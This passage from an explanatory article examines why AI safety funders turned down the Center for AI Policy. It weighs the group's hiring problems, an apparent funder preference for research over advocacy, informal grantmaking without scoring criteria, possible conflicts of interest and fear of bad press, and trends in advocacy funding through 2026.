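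Macroscopic Ventures offered the least. Its president wrote that it had discussed CAIP with some of its advisers and decided against a grant.

### CAIP's own mistakes

Tristan Williams, the former CAIP research fellow, published a post-mortem in September 2025. He had expected to put most of the blame on funders. While he was writing it, several people who knew the funding world told him that CAIP's difficulties came mainly from its own shortcomings, so he gave those more weight.

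The most serious mistake people mentioned to Williams was hiring too quickly. Some employees were poorly suited to their jobs, and the team lacked important skills, such as technical expertise. A reorganisation helped but left some people in the wrong roles. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, which contributed to the early departure of two founding team members. Williams wrote that he wouldn't blame a funder for counting these problems against the group.

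His account deserves some weight because it runs against his own interest. It also fits the fast hiring Green-Lowe described. But Williams does not say which funders knew about these problems, and the published letters contain nothing about hiring.

On the EA Forum, one commenter bet that the real cause was the departure of Thomas Larsen, CAIP's first leader, who was well connected in AI safety. Green-Lowe gave two rather different accounts of why Larsen left in the spring of 2024. In one comment, he wrote that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed in the time left before superintelligence, and wanted to do other work. In a later comment, he wrote that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders had relied far too heavily on this.

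The first account would matter more to a donor, since it means a founder had come to doubt the plan. Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP would most likely fail, but thought the stakes made a small chance of success worth pursuing. Larsen's exit can't have been decisive for every funder, though, because SFF made its award in the second half of 2024, after he had left.

It is also unclear how much CAIP achieved. Williams said "we don't really know." He could point to edits that three congressional offices had accepted, but he thought most of the value was in relationships that would have produced results later. One large donor told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good a group's bills would do if they passed, and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's bills were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good.

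A made-up example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose one group raises the chance of passing a modest bill, worth 10 points, by 5 percentage points. Another raises the chance of passing an ambitious bill, worth 1,000 points, by 0.05 percentage points. Each group produces an expected benefit of half a point. If the second group's true effect is only 0.005 percentage points, its work is worth a tenth as much, but no donor can observe the difference. Donors have to rely on their opinion of the group's political skill, which Open Philanthropy had doubts about.

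### Did funders prefer research?

Green-Lowe's main explanation was that funders were biased towards research. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that good policy ideas do not spread or become law by themselves, and estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into detailed bills or promoted to lawmakers.

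He also answered three arguments for waiting: that nobody yet knows which policies would help, that the movement has not learned how to lobby, and that it has too few people with political experience. He replied that a few policies, such as outside audits, were clearly better than no regulation, and that money and effort could solve the staffing problem. He put the cost of CAIP's strict proposals at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for industry. He weighed this against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at $1 million per life.

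The calculation supports regulation if one accepts the 0.1% figure, but it does not show how much a donation to CAIP would have changed the odds of getting that regulation.

To explain why funders saw things differently, Green-Lowe examined the public biographies of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. He counted people with mixed backgrounds as fractions of an expert:

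| Background | People | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close call | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **31** | **5** | **19** |

This gives nearly four researchers for each political expert. He chose the weights himself, and the close calls seem to include jobs that Longview had not yet filled. But even if all five close calls counted as full political experts and none as researchers, researchers would still outnumber political experts by more than two to one.

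Funders told him that they also consulted outside experts. He replied that some of these experts were new to Washington, and that grantmakers could ignore their advice without consequence. He noted that Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, just after turning CAIP down.

Williams estimated from published grants that under 2% of AI safety funding went to direct, 501(c)(4)-style advocacy. Many such grants are private, so he was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5%, which would be about $20 million a year if, as Williams guessed, AI safety received $800 million a year. CAIP's minimum budget would have been 8% of that $20 million.

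These numbers make it plausible that advocacy was underfunded, and the LTFF manager who found advocacy unpromising is direct evidence of the attitude Green-Lowe described. This evidence explains less about the other refusals. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had to choose among advocacy groups, and an SFF recommender preferred other US policy organisations. Longview's "opportunities in AI policy" could have been research or advocacy.

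Open Philanthropy did fund advocacy elsewhere. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, cites Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) group. That sum would have covered CAIP's minimum budget for almost two years. ARI's experience is a likelier reason for the difference than its bipartisanship, which the post suggests may have made it acceptable, because CAIP also courted both parties. Williams described ARI as having the largest team in the field and considerable traditional policy-making experience, which Open Philanthropy found lacking in CAIP.

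Funders may also have had good reasons for setting a high bar for advocacy. Williams accepted that advocacy can do lasting harm, by making AI a partisan issue or by helping to pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. Wasted research usually costs only the money spent on it. He was less persuaded that groups with similar aims compete for policymakers' time, because a staffer who becomes interested in AI may agree to more meetings. He thought the bar should be higher for advocacy than for research, but not as high as funders had set it.

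### Would a scoring system have helped?

Green-Lowe also complained that funders relied on intuition. Before joining CAIP, he had spent five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Applicants there knew the criteria in advance. For example, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and the results were public.

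He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, but with the freedom to overrule the score if they explained why. LTFF came closest among the funders he criticised. Its managers rated applications from -5 to +5 and funded those whose average rating passed a threshold, but they had no shared list of criteria for a high rating.

One grantmaker objected that groups would focus on raising their scores. If funders counted meetings with Congress, an advocacy group could fill its calendar with meetings with junior staffers who had no influence. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, just as he had checked both the number of beds in a shelter and their condition.

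Political influence is harder to inspect than beds, however. Dividing CAIP's whole $2 million budget by its 406 meetings gives about $4,900 per meeting, but that figure doesn't measure whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

An LTFF manager told Green-Lowe that no functional fund used formal criteria, but the examples from other foundations contradict this. Another LTFF manager had once suggested rating projects in "microdooms" averted per dollar, the unit CAIP had used to estimate its own impact. He later decided that making correct estimates was too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to make "best guess qualitative judgements."

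Grantmakers were also short of time. Oliver Habryka, the former LTFF grantmaker, replied to Green-Lowe that very few qualified people wanted to do grantmaking full-time, and that part-timers take just as long to assess but do much less work. Green-Lowe thought the largest funders could afford to fix this. He estimated that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and calculated that a small part of the normal overhead on that sum would pay for two people to write and explain scoring rules.

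Green-Lowe makes a good case that applicants deserved clearer answers. The AI safety group Apart Research and a Brookings Institution director who had proposed a communications project had similar complaints about Open Philanthropy. Green-Lowe wrote that he might have turned down the work, or changed CAIP's plans, if he had known in 2023 what donors expected. But a scoring system might also have rejected CAIP, giving it a low mark for lobbying instead of a sentence about it. The informal process explains why he couldn't learn more about the decision, but it explains much less about why CAIP was turned down.

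### Investments in AI companies and fear of bad press

Some forum commenters suspected a conflict of interest. Many large funders have invested in AI companies or are close to people who have, and a group that slowed AI down could cost those companies money. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president.

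The commenters offered no evidence that this affected CAIP's application. The one who raised the personal ties suggested that people who like and trust an AI company may hire and fund others who share that view, but did not accuse anyone of greed. Williams thought profit was an unlikely motive, but found it plausible that some major figures trusted the companies to act responsibly and so considered lobbying premature.

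Tallinn invested in Anthropic and still funded CAIP, so he is a counterexample to the simple version of this explanation. The subtler version could still be true of other funders.

There is slightly more evidence that funders feared publicity. A government relations professional suggested on the EA Forum that press coverage such as Politico's had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, but said they did not know whether this had influenced any decision about CAIP. Open Philanthropy's phrase "heightened sensitivities" could refer to this, among other things. In a 2026 conversation published by Austin Chen of Manifund, Habryka said staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had told him that much of its giving was meant to put it in a better position to direct future money, including by protecting its funders' reputation. Habryka was planning a rival funding system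 at the time.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have backed away from advocacy groups altogether, though, since it made its grant to ARI about five months after the Politico article circulated. If the bad press mattered, it made Open Philanthropy choosier about which groups to fund.

### Were the refusals themselves a warning?

The commenter who warned small donors about adverse selection also argued that if politics were the only problem, the funders could have privately recommended CAIP to donors with fewer constraints, or said publicly that they thought well of it. Green-Lowe reported that one reason for a refusal was that the funder had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. The commenter thought this could be a very good reason if the third parties were well informed, since critics often want to stay anonymous.

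Green-Lowe answered that he would probably have accepted a specific criticism, such as the name of someone CAIP had offended or an explanation of why its proposals were unrealistic. The closest he got was Open Philanthropy's criticism of his lobbying record and an LTFF manager's criticism of his message, but neither included examples he could check.

The eight refusals are some evidence against CAIP, but they don't amount to eight independent judgments. The list in the appeal included Manifund, which said it had never spoken with CAIP before, and LTFF, where one manager admitted knowing little about the group. Others relied on outside advice. If several funders asked the same few people in Washington, one bad opinion could have led to several refusals.

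### Advocacy money by late 2026

Total funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, and that over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures.

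It is harder to tell how much of the new money has reached lobbyists. According to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, the CAIS Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million. The author's search found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made that year from its fund for advanced AI. A commenter pointed out several that the search had missed, but the author believed they had all gone to 501(c)(3) organisations.

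There were also signs of growth. Anthropic gave $20 million to start a bipartisan advocacy group that campaigns on child safety, workers and protections for the public. That gift equals the amount Williams's figures imply for the whole field in a year, though it came from a company that new AI laws would regulate. Longview said its AI team had supported US policy advocacy in 2025 and that it had six AI grantmakers going into 2026. It does not publish most of its grants, so outsiders cannot see which groups benefited.

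LTFF is closing, and EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time team, which addresses one of Green-Lowe's complaints about LTFF. It plans to make fast, early grants for technical safety and AI governance, accepting that some will fail.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has become less dependable for advocates, according to Habryka. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds, and applicants needed an early award, called a Speculation Grant, to be sure of consideration. Habryka told Chen that SFF had suddenly blocked these grants for all advocacy organisations, including about 25 that had been told to expect money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. SFF's reasons are not public, and it could still fund these organisations, but CAIP had run out of money while waiting for similar funding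 decisions.
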